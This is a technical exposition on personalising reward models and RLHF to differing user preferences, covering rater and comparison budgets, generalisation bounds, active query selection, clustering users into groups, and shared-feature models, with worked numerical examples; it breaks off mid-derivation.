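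Participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same responses, and Dong and colleagues' measures of disagreement can't be calculated directly. The survey they filled in beforehand gives a rough idea of where they differ. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. But these general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants gave for their choices in the conversations.

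Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators chose the best of four responses to their own prompts and to prompts the researchers supplied. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. With ten answers, the estimate of how people are split on any one prompt has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but the average over thousands of prompts is much more precise.

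TL;DR has far fewer raters, each with far more data. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who contributed the most. If those five supplied even a tenth of the 179,000 samples, they averaged about 3,600 comparisons each.

Solving $n = dv/T$ for $d$ gives the largest number of features a separate model for each rater could have and still match the pooled model. With $v = 4$, this is $nT/4$.

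| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Features at $T = 0.25$ | Features at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | 4 | 17 |
| TL;DR, five busiest annotators | 5 | 3,600 (assumed) | 225 | 900 |

PRISM has so little data per person that pooling beats separate models, unless a handful of features can describe the differences between people. Dong and colleagues also consider PRISM too small for modelling individual annotators well. Community Alignment has over three times as much data per person, but still only enough for a small model of each. Both datasets have many raters, which suits methods that learn shared features from everyone.

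Separate models are realistic for the TL;DR annotators, but not with unrestricted weights on a 4,096-dimensional embedding. Each such model would need about 65,500 comparisons at $T = 0.25$, and the five annotators would average only about 36,000 even if they had made all 179,000 judgements. Separate models may also bring little benefit, since personalised methods hardly improved on a pooled model in Dong and colleagues' tests on this dataset. Five people are too few to represent a population of future users.

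### Responses that let people disagree

People can express a preference only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two groups of users who write that they are struggling with a loss. One group would like a reply that affirms their faith and the other a secular one. If the language model writes only secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal the difference between the groups.

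To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Three of the responses represented the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values, usually secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus an emphasis on economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the participants. A set of four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

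Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely.

They tested the effect on training with the prompts from PRISM, using a language model as a rater that always preferred one known value. The rater preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, to untrained ones about as often as chance would predict. It preferred models fine-tuned on diverse responses from one model around 70–90% of the time. Because the same rater labelled the training data and judged the results, the experiment shows that the diverse responses made the preference learnable, but not that real people would prefer the trained models.

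The break-even formula accounts for this through $v$, which roughly quadruples when the responses differ by half as much. In the one-feature example with $T = 0.25$, the break-even point rises from 16 comparisons to 64 when the responses differ by half a unit instead of one. This is a particular problem for PRISM, because about 70% of its comparisons come from later turns, where both responses are from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these responses are more alike and that participants score them more similarly.

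Diverse responses have a drawback for pooled models, since Shirali and colleagues showed that the ranking such a model learns depends on which responses raters saw. The measured disagreement rate will also be higher than it would be for the responses users normally get.

### More raters or more comparisons from each

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose whether to ask more people or ask each person more questions. Barreto and colleagues analyse how this choice affects the difference between a reward model's loss on its training data and its loss over the whole population. The loss for a comparison is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the response the person chose. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale this loss to lie between 0 and 1.

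Let $N$ raters, drawn independently from the population, make $n$ comparisons each. For any model $c$ chosen before seeing the data, their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L(c) - \hat L(c)| \le \frac{1}{3N}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,gN\left(\frac{V_w}{n} + V_b\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

- $L(c)$ is the expected loss on a new comparison by a user drawn from the population, and $\hat L(c)$ is the average loss on the $nN$ comparisons collected.
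- $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, so 95% confidence means $\delta = 0.05$ and $g \approx 3.69$.
- $V_w$ is the within-rater variance: how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people.
- $V_b$ is the between-rater variance: how much people's average losses differ. It is high when the model predicts some people much better than others, so it isn't the same as $T$.

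The proof treats each rater's average loss as one observation. The variance of that average is $V_w/n + V_b$, because averaging over more comparisons reduces the noise within a rater but not the differences between raters. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent observations can differ from its expected value, then gives a quadratic equation whose larger solution is the bound.

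Suppose the within-rater variance is 0.04, the between-rater variance is 0.01, and the developer wants 95% confidence.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, the bound never falls below 0.042, however many comparisons they make, because the sample may contain too many or too few people who are easy to predict, and asking the same people more questions can't correct that. For 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about seven times smaller when 10,000 raters make one each than when 100 raters make 100 each. Barreto and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one.

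They recognise that this may not be practical. Recruiting and briefing each rater also costs money. If that costs as much as $q$ comparisons, the variance of the average loss for a given budget is lowest when each rater makes $n = \sqrt{qV_w/V_b}$ comparisons. With the variances above and $q = 25$, $n$ is ten.

Proposition 1 applies to one model fixed in advance, but training picks the best-looking model out of a large set $\mathcal{C}$. Let $c^*$ be the model in the set with the lowest population loss and $\tilde c$ the one with the lowest training loss. Proposition 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

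$$L(\tilde c) \le L(c^*) + 2\inf_{\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{3N}\left(g_\alpha + \sqrt{g_\alpha^2 + 18\,N g_\alpha\left(\frac{V_w}{n}+V_b\right)}\right) + 2\alpha\right], \qquad g_\alpha = \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|}{\delta}.$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_\alpha$ is the smallest subset of $\mathcal{C}$ such that every model in $\mathcal{C}$ has a counterpart in the subset whose loss differs from its own by at most $\alpha$ on any comparison. Its size $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ measures how flexible $\mathcal{C}$ is. The symbol $\inf_\alpha$ means that we choose the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that makes the bound lowest. The variances $V_w$ and $V_b$ are now those of the model in $\mathcal{C}$ whose loss varies most. The factor of two is there because the training data can make $\tilde c$ look better than it is and $c^*$ look worse.

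Making the set of models more flexible raises the bound only through a logarithm, so the increase is fairly small at first. If a million models are enough to cover the set, $g_\alpha$ is 17.5, compared with 3.69 for a single model. With the same variances, and leaving out the terms in $\alpha$, the excess loss is then at most 0.28 if 100 raters make 100 comparisons each, and at most 0.028 if 10,000 raters make one each.

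Collecting one comparison per rater is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which a per-user model needs at least several comparisons from its user. Barreto and colleagues' bound is about how well training loss predicts loss over a population, whereas the break-even calculation is about estimating one person's weights. A pollster can measure national opinion by asking thousands of people one question each and still know very little about any of them.

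A dataset with one comparison per rater can help fit and test a pooled model, but it doesn't show whether people who make one choice also tend to make another.

Proposition 2 has the same limit, which enters through the size of $\mathcal{C}_\alpha$. If each user has a completely separate model, and covering the possibilities for one user takes $M$ models, then covering all combinations for $U$ users takes up to $M^U$. The logarithm is then $U\ln M$, which grows in proportion to the number of users, so the bound becomes small only when the number of draws $N$ is much larger than $U$. Since raters are drawn with replacement, this means drawing each user many times, and so collecting several comparisons per person.

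A compromise can serve both purposes. Suppose 500 raters make 20 comparisons each. With the same variances as before, the bound in Proposition 1 is 0.016, well below the 0.043 for 100 raters. If three of each rater's 20 comparisons repeat earlier ones, the developer gets 1,500 repeated answers for measuring noise. If another five come from a common list of 100, about 25 people judge each item. The developer can spread each rater's remaining 12 comparisons over as many different prompts as possible.

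### Choosing questions for a new user

The developer can choose which comparisons to show a new user. In tests with artificial users, Barreto and colleagues learned a model's features from other raters, then adapted it well to each new user with 30 comparisons. Better-chosen comparisons could reduce that number.

One approach is to ask about whatever the existing answers leave most uncertain. Let $z$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, and $p$ the predicted probability that the user chooses the first. The comparisons made so far provide the information matrix

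$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top},$$

and a further comparison multiplies its determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,z^{\top}I^{-1}z$. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Suppose a user has answered nine questions about warmth and one about brevity, each with a one-unit difference and a 50% predicted probability. Another question about warmth multiplies the determinant by 1.11, but another about brevity doubles it.

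Statisticians call this D-optimal design. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses it to choose both the comparison and the person who should judge it. The paper assumes that raters differ only in reliability, which can vary by subject. That makes sense for sending a legal question to a lawyer, but it could be harmful when raters have different tastes. If the developer estimates reliability from past choices, someone whose tastes are the opposite of the majority's will appear completely unreliable, and the method will stop selecting them.

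*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that looks for the response to one particular question that the user would like best. This is an easier goal than estimating the user's weights accurately.

1. A language model writes a varied pool of responses, 20 in most of the text experiments.
2. UserAlign estimates the user's weights from the comparisons so far and takes the response with the highest estimated reward.
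3. It keeps a set of all the weights that are still plausible, and looks for the response that could beat the current favourite by the most under any of them.
4. The user compares the two, and UserAlign updates the estimate and the plausible set.
5. When no response could beat the favourite by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$, the user gets the favourite.

If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the weights have a known maximum length, the version with a statistical confidence set returns a response within $\epsilon$ of the best in the pool with high probability. Pădurean and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons it makes before stopping. The bound grows roughly as $M^2\log M$ for a pool of $M$ responses and also increases with the number of features, so a session could still be long. With the settings of their text experiments (64 features, a maximum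 length of 3 and 95% confidence), the formula for the confidence set can't rule out any weights until the user has made about 450 comparisons.

To speed things up, UserAlign assumes that users never make a mistake. Each answer eliminates all weights that would give the rejected response a higher reward, which removes a large part of the plausible set. Pădurean and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for short sessions in which people know what they want. But a single mistake permanently eliminates the user's true weights, and someone who picks their preferred response 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten comparisons without one. UserAlign may still find a good response after a mistake, and if no weights are left, it goes back to the statistical estimate.

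They tested the method with 960 people recruited online, who looked for either a suggestion about food, from a pool of 20, or an image, from a pool of 40. One version of the control method asked about random pairs and then fitted weights in the ordinary way. At the end, participants compared the chosen response with the language model's default one. These are the win rates for people who followed their own tastes:

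| Task | Comparisons | Response picked at random | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking users to compare any pairs, even random ones. Five random pairs raised the win rate for food from 44% to 73%, and choosing the pairs carefully added six points. The standard errors are between three and four points for both methods, so no difference between them in the table is conclusive by itself. Careful selection helped more when participants played a character with a written description, with a win rate for food of 89.2% after ten comparisons, against 78.3% for random pairs. People playing a described character probably answer more consistently, and UserAlign assumes consistent answers.

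Five or ten comparisons can be enough here, even with 64 features, because picking one of 20 responses requires much less information than estimating 64 weights. If users never made mistakes, comparing each winner with the next response would find the best of 20 in 19 comparisons, without using any features. UserAlign also treats every question separately, so a user who asks ten questions must repeat the process ten times. Weights on shared features carry over from one prompt to the next, which makes the initial comparisons more useful for someone who keeps using the product.

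## One model for each group of users

If 1,000 users fall into five equal groups whose members have similar tastes, each group's reward model can learn from 200 people's comparisons, and heterogeneity bias comes only from the remaining differences within each group. But the developer usually doesn't know which users belong together and has to infer this from the same comparisons that train the models.

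### Fitting groups and models together

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, analysed clustering users as one way to personalise a model, alongside blending data and blending models. Park and colleagues adapted the idea to comparisons. Their algorithm starts with $k$ features learned from all users together, and gives each group its own weights on those features. Write $\theta_g$ for the weights of group $g$, and $P_{\theta}(i,j)$ for the probability that a reward model with weights $\theta$ assigns to user $i$'s choice in comparison $j$. The aim is to find the $K$ weight vectors that maximise

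$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{g\le K}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P_{\theta_g}(i,j).$$

The maximum inside the sum puts each user in the group whose model best explains their choices. The best weights and the best groups depend on each other, so a developer can alternate between fitting the weights and reassigning users to groups.

1. Start with $K$ reward models, for example by fitting each one to a randomly chosen user.
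2. Calculate how probable each model makes each user's choices, and move the user to the group with the best model.
3. Refit each group's model to all its members' comparisons.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nobody moves.
5. Train one language model for each group.

Neither moving users between groups nor refitting the models can lower the total log-likelihood, so the process converges. It may converge on a poor grouping, so it makes sense to run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

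Park and colleagues also describe a practical version, ClusterDPO, based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO treats $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ as the reward of a response, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages drift from $\pi_0$. ClusterDPO starts by fitting $K$ language models to $K$ random users and putting everyone else in a random group. In each round it draws $K$ users at random, moves each to the language model that best explains their choices, and takes a few training steps on their comparisons. At the end it reassigns every user.

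The ClusterDPO paper presents this as expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden groups. Full EM gives each user a probability of belonging to each group, but ClusterDPO assigns each user to a single group. This hard assignment makes a big difference when users have made few comparisons.

Park and colleagues tested a two-group split of the five busiest TL;DR annotators, with 5,373 training comparisons from each annotator. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, group models predicted held-out choices better than a pooled model did ($p < 0.006$), provided that training also adjusted the language model's upper layers. They ran each method three times, and the significance test is evidence that the improvement wasn't a fluke of one training run. But a sample of five people is too small to establish whether grouping would help other annotators.

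### Bias and variance in the guarantee

To measure how far users in a group differ, Park and colleagues use label discrepancy. For users $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathrm{disc}(i,j)=\max_r\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_i[\log P_r]-\mathbb{E}_j[\log P_r]\,\Big|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average over the comparisons user $i$ might make and $r$ ranges over every reward model under consideration. If the discrepancy is small, every reward model explains the two users' choices about equally well.

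Suppose warmth is the only feature and the two responses always differ by one unit of it. If users $i$ and $j$ pick the warmer response with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, a model with weight $t$ gives a difference of $(p_i-p_j)t$, so the discrepancy is $|p_i-p_j|$ times the largest weight allowed. Users with weights of +0.5 and −0.5 pick the warmer response 62% and 38% of the time, so their discrepancy is 0.24 if the maximum weight is 1. Doubling the maximum would double the discrepancy, although neither user has changed. Users with identical tastes can also have a high discrepancy if they judge different kinds of prompts.

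Theorem 3.4 bounds how much reward users lose, on average, when each gets the language model for their assigned group instead of the best one for them personally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss is at most

$$c\,\kappa\left[\frac{\log(2K/\delta)+kK\log(n/k)}{n}+\frac{k\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{nN}+\bar D^{\,2}+\left(\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}_0/\delta)}{nN}\right)^{2}\right]^{1/4}.$$

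- $\bar D$ is the average label discrepancy between a user and the combined data of their group.
- $\mathcal{N}$ measures how flexible the reward models are when the features also have to be learned, and $\mathcal{N}_0$ how flexible they are once the features are fixed.
- $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the logistic function's smallest slope over the possible reward gaps. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is about 9.5.
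- $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

The theorem requires that the features can represent every user's reward, that users' weights are spread over all $k$ dimensions, and that the training comparisons cover the kinds of response any language model under consideration might write. Adding groups increases the variance terms containing $K$ and reduces the discrepancy $\bar D$, which is the bias.

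The fourth root makes the guarantee weak, since halving the bound, apart from the bias, takes sixteen times as many comparisons per user. The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice. Park and colleagues first bound the loss in average log-likelihood, and this bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The squared error in users' reward gaps is at most a constant times that loss. The reward lost by training on those gaps is proportional to the square root of the squared error, so it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. In their guarantee for shared features, the log-likelihood bound shrinks faster, as $1/n$, so halving the final bound takes only four times the data. They attribute the slower rate for groups to having to cover every possible assignment of users to groups, and to the gap between a maximum over groups and its expected value.

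The term $kK\log(n/k)/n$ is also surprising, because it doesn't fall as more users join. With eight features, five groups and 20 comparisons per user, $kK/n$ is 2 whether there are a hundred users or a million. Yet a thousand users supply 20,000 comparisons for estimating only 40 group weights. Park and colleagues take this term from a lemma they credit to Mansour and colleagues.

A counting argument indicates that the term is a looseness of the analysis. For any fixed assignment and weights, the average log-likelihood is an average of $nN$ independent bounded terms, so its error is of order $1/\sqrt{nN}$. There are $K^N$ ways to assign the users, and the number of weight settings needed to cover the possibilities has a logarithm of about $kK$, up to a further logarithmic factor. A bound that holds for all of them at once depends on the logarithm of their number. This replaces $kK/n$ with

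$$\frac{N\log K+kK}{nN}=\frac{\log K}{n}+\frac{kK}{nN}.$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.002. The first comes from having to work out which group a user belongs to, and only more comparisons from that user can lower it. The second comes from estimating the group weights, and it falls as users join. If everyone in a group has exactly the same rewards, the method that Park and colleagues use for shared features also applies to the grouped model, and one of the two square roots disappears.

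### When users end up in the wrong group

Suppose half of a large population has a weight of +0.5 on warmth and the other half has −0.5, and every comparison is between two responses that differ by one unit of warmth. A pooled model estimates a weight of zero, so its squared error is 0.25 for every user. If the developer knows the two possible weights, a user most likely belongs to the group whose preference matches most of their choices.

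With five comparisons per user, going by the majority of a user's choices puts 28% of users in the wrong group. Each misplaced user gets a weight that is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 0.28, slightly worse than pooling. With 25 comparisons, only 10% of users are misplaced, and grouping is much more accurate than pooling. If the groups had stronger tastes and chose their preferred side 80% of the time, only 6% of users would be misplaced after five comparisons.

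In practice, the algorithm also has to estimate the group weights, and hard assignment exaggerates them. The "warm" group contains everyone who chose the warm reply at least three times out of five. That includes some people from the other half who did so by chance, and leaves out people from the warm half who happened to choose the blunt reply more often. Within this group the warm reply wins 71% of choices rather than 62%, so the fitted weights are about ±0.89. Recruiting more users won't correct them. The squared error rises to 0.66, more than twice that of pooling.

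Soft assignment avoids this exaggeration. EM gives user $i$ a probability of belonging to each group,

$$q_{ig}\;\propto\;\eta_g\prod_{j=1}^{n}P_{\theta_g}(i,j),$$

where $\eta_g$ is the group's share of the population. When EM refits a group's model, each user's comparisons count in proportion to $q_{ig}$. The user's own reward is then an average of the group rewards with the same probabilities as weights. Someone who chose the warm reply three times out of five has a 62% chance of belonging to the warm group and an estimated weight of 0.12. After five warm choices out of five, the chance is 92% and the estimate is 0.42.

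| Method | Squared error, 5 comparisons | Squared error, 25 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate (approximate) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Hard groups, weights known | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Hard groups, weights fitted | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Soft groups | 0.19 | 0.08 |

With fitted weights, hard assignment becomes better than pooling at 13 comparisons per user. Soft assignment already beats pooling at five, because it keeps ambiguous users near the average. The figures for soft assignment assume that there are two groups and enough users to estimate each group's weights and size accurately. If the population doesn't divide cleanly into two groups, soft assignment loses some of its advantage.

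### Choosing the number of groups

Adding groups always improves the best possible fit to the training data, so developers have to choose $K$ using comparisons they didn't use to fit the models or assign users to groups. Suppose each user makes five comparisons between a warm and a blunt response but has no preference for either. If the developer assigns users to a warm or blunt group based on those choices, the groups will match 69% of the same choices on average, but only 50% of new ones.

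For seen users, the developer can hold out a few comparisons from each person, assign the person to a group using the rest, and calculate the log-likelihood of the held-out comparisons. For unseen users, the developer has to hold out whole people, fit the group models without them, assign each person to a group using their first few comparisons, and score the models on the remainder. The best number of groups, $K$, may be smaller for unseen users if they answer fewer questions before being assigned. The average score should give each user equal weight, because otherwise a few prolific raters can determine $K$.

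It's also worth fitting the groups several times, from different starting points and on random halves of the users, to see whether the same pairs of people are put in the same group. If they often aren't, the groups may not be real, or there may be too few comparisons per person to find them. Unstable groups can still improve predictions, but a developer shouldn't treat them as types of people.

Each group also needs enough data to support its own model. The earlier break-even calculation applies to whole groups too. If a small group's weights differ from the rest of the population's by a squared distance $S$, and its members make $m$ comparisons altogether, a separate model for the group beats pooling once

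$$m > \frac{dv}{S}.$$

With 64 features, $v=4$ and $S=1$, the threshold is 256 comparisons, or about 13 people who make 20 each. If $S$ is 0.25, the threshold rises to 1,024 comparisons, or 52 people. These estimates don't account for the effect of putting users in the wrong group.

Grouping can help even if tastes vary continuously, without natural groups, when people differ along a single dimension. If their weights follow a normal distribution, the best two groups leave 36% of the variance between users as bias, and the best five leave 8%. But with eight independent features, splitting the population in two along each takes 256 groups, so a thousand users would provide about four people per group. A few groups work well when users have one or two major disagreements, but poorly when they have many small ones that combine differently in each person.

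### Groups known in advance

Sometimes the developer already knows a user's group, such as their country, language or profession. A new user can then have a group model from their first prompt, without making any comparisons. But these groups may explain little of the disagreement between users. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people from the same country differed a lot. If the total variance between users' weights is 0.25 and country accounts for a tenth of it, country models only lower the bias from 0.25 to 0.225.

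A developer may still want a single language model for everyone, even after fitting separate reward models. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train this model for whichever group is worst off. They find the groups with the alternating procedure described above, using hard assignment, and then look for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

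The last term penalises drift from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm calculates the average reward each group would get from the current language model, then updates the model in favour of the group with the lowest average.

In the first test, on film reviews, 80% of the simulated comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. The two groups' preferences don't conflict, so one language model can satisfy both.

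In larger tests, GPT-4 played 60 training users, 30 for each of two written preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every user in the right group on each of three datasets. Simulated users who follow written instructions are probably easier to sort than people. The researchers also measured the harm from pooling when groups differ in size. With equal groups, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

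They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses with the original's from each group's point of view. The table gives win rates for the two groups in each dataset.

| Dataset | MaxMin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
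| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even mix of users for the group models, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled model for equal groups. The gains over that model range from one to eight points, but each win rate has a standard error of about seven points because the test used only 50 prompts. The results are consistent with a benefit but don't establish one, and they don't show that the method can protect a group that is small in the training data.

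Comparisons alone also can't determine which group is "worst off", because they only show how rewards within a group differ from one another. Adding five to all of one group's rewards could stop it from being the worst off without changing any of its predicted choices. One convention is to subtract each group's average reward under the starting language model, so that the worst-off group is the one that has gained least from training. This still assumes that a point of reward means the same for every group.

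### Sharing features between groups

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. It found that separate group models served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank, and that the minority needed about 20% of the data to approach parity with the majority. A group of ten people who make 20 comparisons each has only 200 comparisons to train its own reward model, however large the rest of the dataset is.

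Their alternative assumes that the developer knows the groups, and it lets the groups share features. The reward for group $g$ is $\phi(x,y)^\top Bw_g$, where $\phi$ is a $d$-dimensional embedding, $B$ is a matrix shared by all groups that maps the embedding to $k$ features, and $w_g$ is the group's own set of weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. All the data helps to estimate $B$, so the minority's comparisons are mainly needed to estimate $w_g$. The developer then trains the language model for the worst-off group, as before.

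They tested this on film reviews from IMDb and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority put 70% of its weight on positivity and 30% on brevity. For maths, both groups put 20% of their weight on correctness, but the majority put the other 80% on brevity and the minority put it on explaining through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A language model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths.

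| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features between groups helped at every minority size on film reviews. On maths, it helped the smallest minorities but did worse than separate models once the minority reached 15%. Win rates against the model trained on the true rewards also crossed over. At a 5% minority share, the win rate was 5% for separate models and 25% for shared features. At a 20% share, the rates were 32% and 23%. This fits the usual trade-off between bias and variance, but the exact crossover is uncertain. Separate models scored higher on maths at a 1% share than at 5%, and more data shouldn't lower scores, so chance differences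 between training runs may be large. The tests also favoured sharing because the groups' preferences overlapped by design.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that, for every group, the error with shared features falls as $\sqrt{d/(nN)}$, where $nN$ is the total number of comparisons. For separate models, it falls as $\sqrt{d/m_g}$, where $m_g$ is the number from that group. The result for shared features needs a further condition to hold for groups of every size. If a group made no comparisons, its weights $w_g$ couldn't be estimated from the data, even if everyone else made millions.

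Counting the unknown parameters suggests a squared error of order $dk/(nN)+k/m_g$ instead. With $d=4{,}096$ embedding dimensions, $k=8$ features, $nN=20{,}000$ comparisons overall and $m_g=200$ from the minority, this is about 1.7, compared with 20 for a separate model. Sharing features is still far better, but the minority has to supply enough comparisons to estimate its own weights on them.

Their other claim is about how many comparisons it takes to protect the worst-off group. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible result, the method needs a number of comparisons that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, as in ordinary RLHF, and never fewer than it takes to identify the worst-off group. The number needed to identify that group grows as $1/\Delta^4$ when the groups are hard to tell apart. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in entropy between the worst-off group and the next closest, where a group's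 entropy measures how varied the responses would be from a language model ideal for that group alone. Halving $\Delta$ therefore multiplies the number needed by sixteen. The proof relies on the worst-off group having the highest entropy. That requires a fixed zero point for rewards, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether it is worst off but doesn't change its entropy.

### Groups without rater identifiers

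All these methods rely on rater or group identifiers. Without them, differences between groups can be indistinguishable from noise. If two groups of equal size weight warmth at +0.5 and −0.5, their pooled choices split 50/50 on every comparison, however much the responses differ in warmth. Indifferent raters would produce the same split, so no algorithm can recover the groups.

Other mixtures can be distinguished from a single population. If half of the population has a weight of 1 on warmth and the other half is indifferent, the warmer of two responses that differ by one unit wins 61.6% of the time. A single population with a weight of 0.47 would produce the same rate, but the two explanations predict different rates when the difference in warmth is larger.

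| Difference in warmth | Two groups | One population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| 2 units | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| 3 units | 72.6% | 80.4% |

In principle, choice rates over a continuous range of differences determine the weights and sizes of any finite number of groups, as long as the features are known, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and no two groups have opposite weights. In practice, the groups are hard to identify reliably. At a difference of two units, detecting the gap in the table at two standard errors takes about 1,000 comparisons. The choice rates would also be exactly the same if, instead of two groups, everyone had a weight of 1 but answered at random half the time.

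Linking a few answers from the same person provides much stronger evidence. Suppose each person answers the same question several times, independently. With $K$ groups there are $2K-1$ unknowns: a choice probability for each group and all but one of the group sizes. Each answer per person adds one equation, so two groups need at least three answers per person and five groups need at least nine. Using different questions can reduce that number if the responses share known features, because a group's choices on one question then help to predict its choices on another.

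## Shared features with weights for each user: the guarantees

Splitting people in two along each of eight features produces 256 groups. A shared-feature model can describe the same people with eight weights each. It also lets one person's comparisons help model someone with different tastes, because both people's choices depend on the same features.

Park and colleagues prove the main guarantees for this design. They start from the $d$-dimensional embedding $e(x,y)$ of a prompt and response. A feature function $\psi$ turns it into $k$ features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and the reward is the user's weighted sum of them, as before:

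$$r_u(x,y)=w_u^{\top}\phi(x,y),\qquad \phi(x,y)=\psi\big(e(x,y)\big).$$

The feature map $\psi$ can be linear, multiplying the embedding by a $k\times d$ matrix, or it can be a neural network. Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, and one reply scores one unit higher than another on both. A user with weights of 1 on warmth and −0.5 on brevity has a reward gap of 0.5 and picks that reply 62% of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 and 1 has a gap of 1.2 and picks it 77% of the time.

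### Fitting the features and the weights

Park and colleagues' Algorithm 1 has three steps.

1. Choose the feature function and all $N$ weight vectors together, to maximise the log-likelihood of all $nN$ comparisons. Each weight vector has a maximum length.
2. Keep every combination of features and weights that gives nearly the same reward gaps as the best fit on the users' comparisons. This is the confidence set.
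3. For each user, find the language model whose average reward is highest under the least favourable reward model in the confidence set. The algorithm measures reward relative to a reference model, because adding a constant to every reward would otherwise change the result.

The third step is deliberately pessimistic because a reward model can badly overrate a kind of response that was rare in its training data. Ordinary training would then push the language model towards responses of that kind. Using the least favourable reward model removes much of this incentive.

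The guarantees assume that the first step finds the exact maximum. In the linear case, fitting either the weights or the features with the other fixed is logistic regression. Fitting both together is harder, because the reward multiplies one set of unknowns by the other.

For a new user, Algorithm 2 freezes the features and fits only the $k$ weights to that user's comparisons. It then builds a confidence set and picks a language model as before. With eight features, the fit is a logistic regression with eight unknowns.

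### Two sources of error

Theorem 3.1 bounds how much reward a seen user loses by getting the trained language model instead of a target model, which can be the best one for that user. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and leaving out a regularisation term that can be as small as the developer likes, the loss is at most

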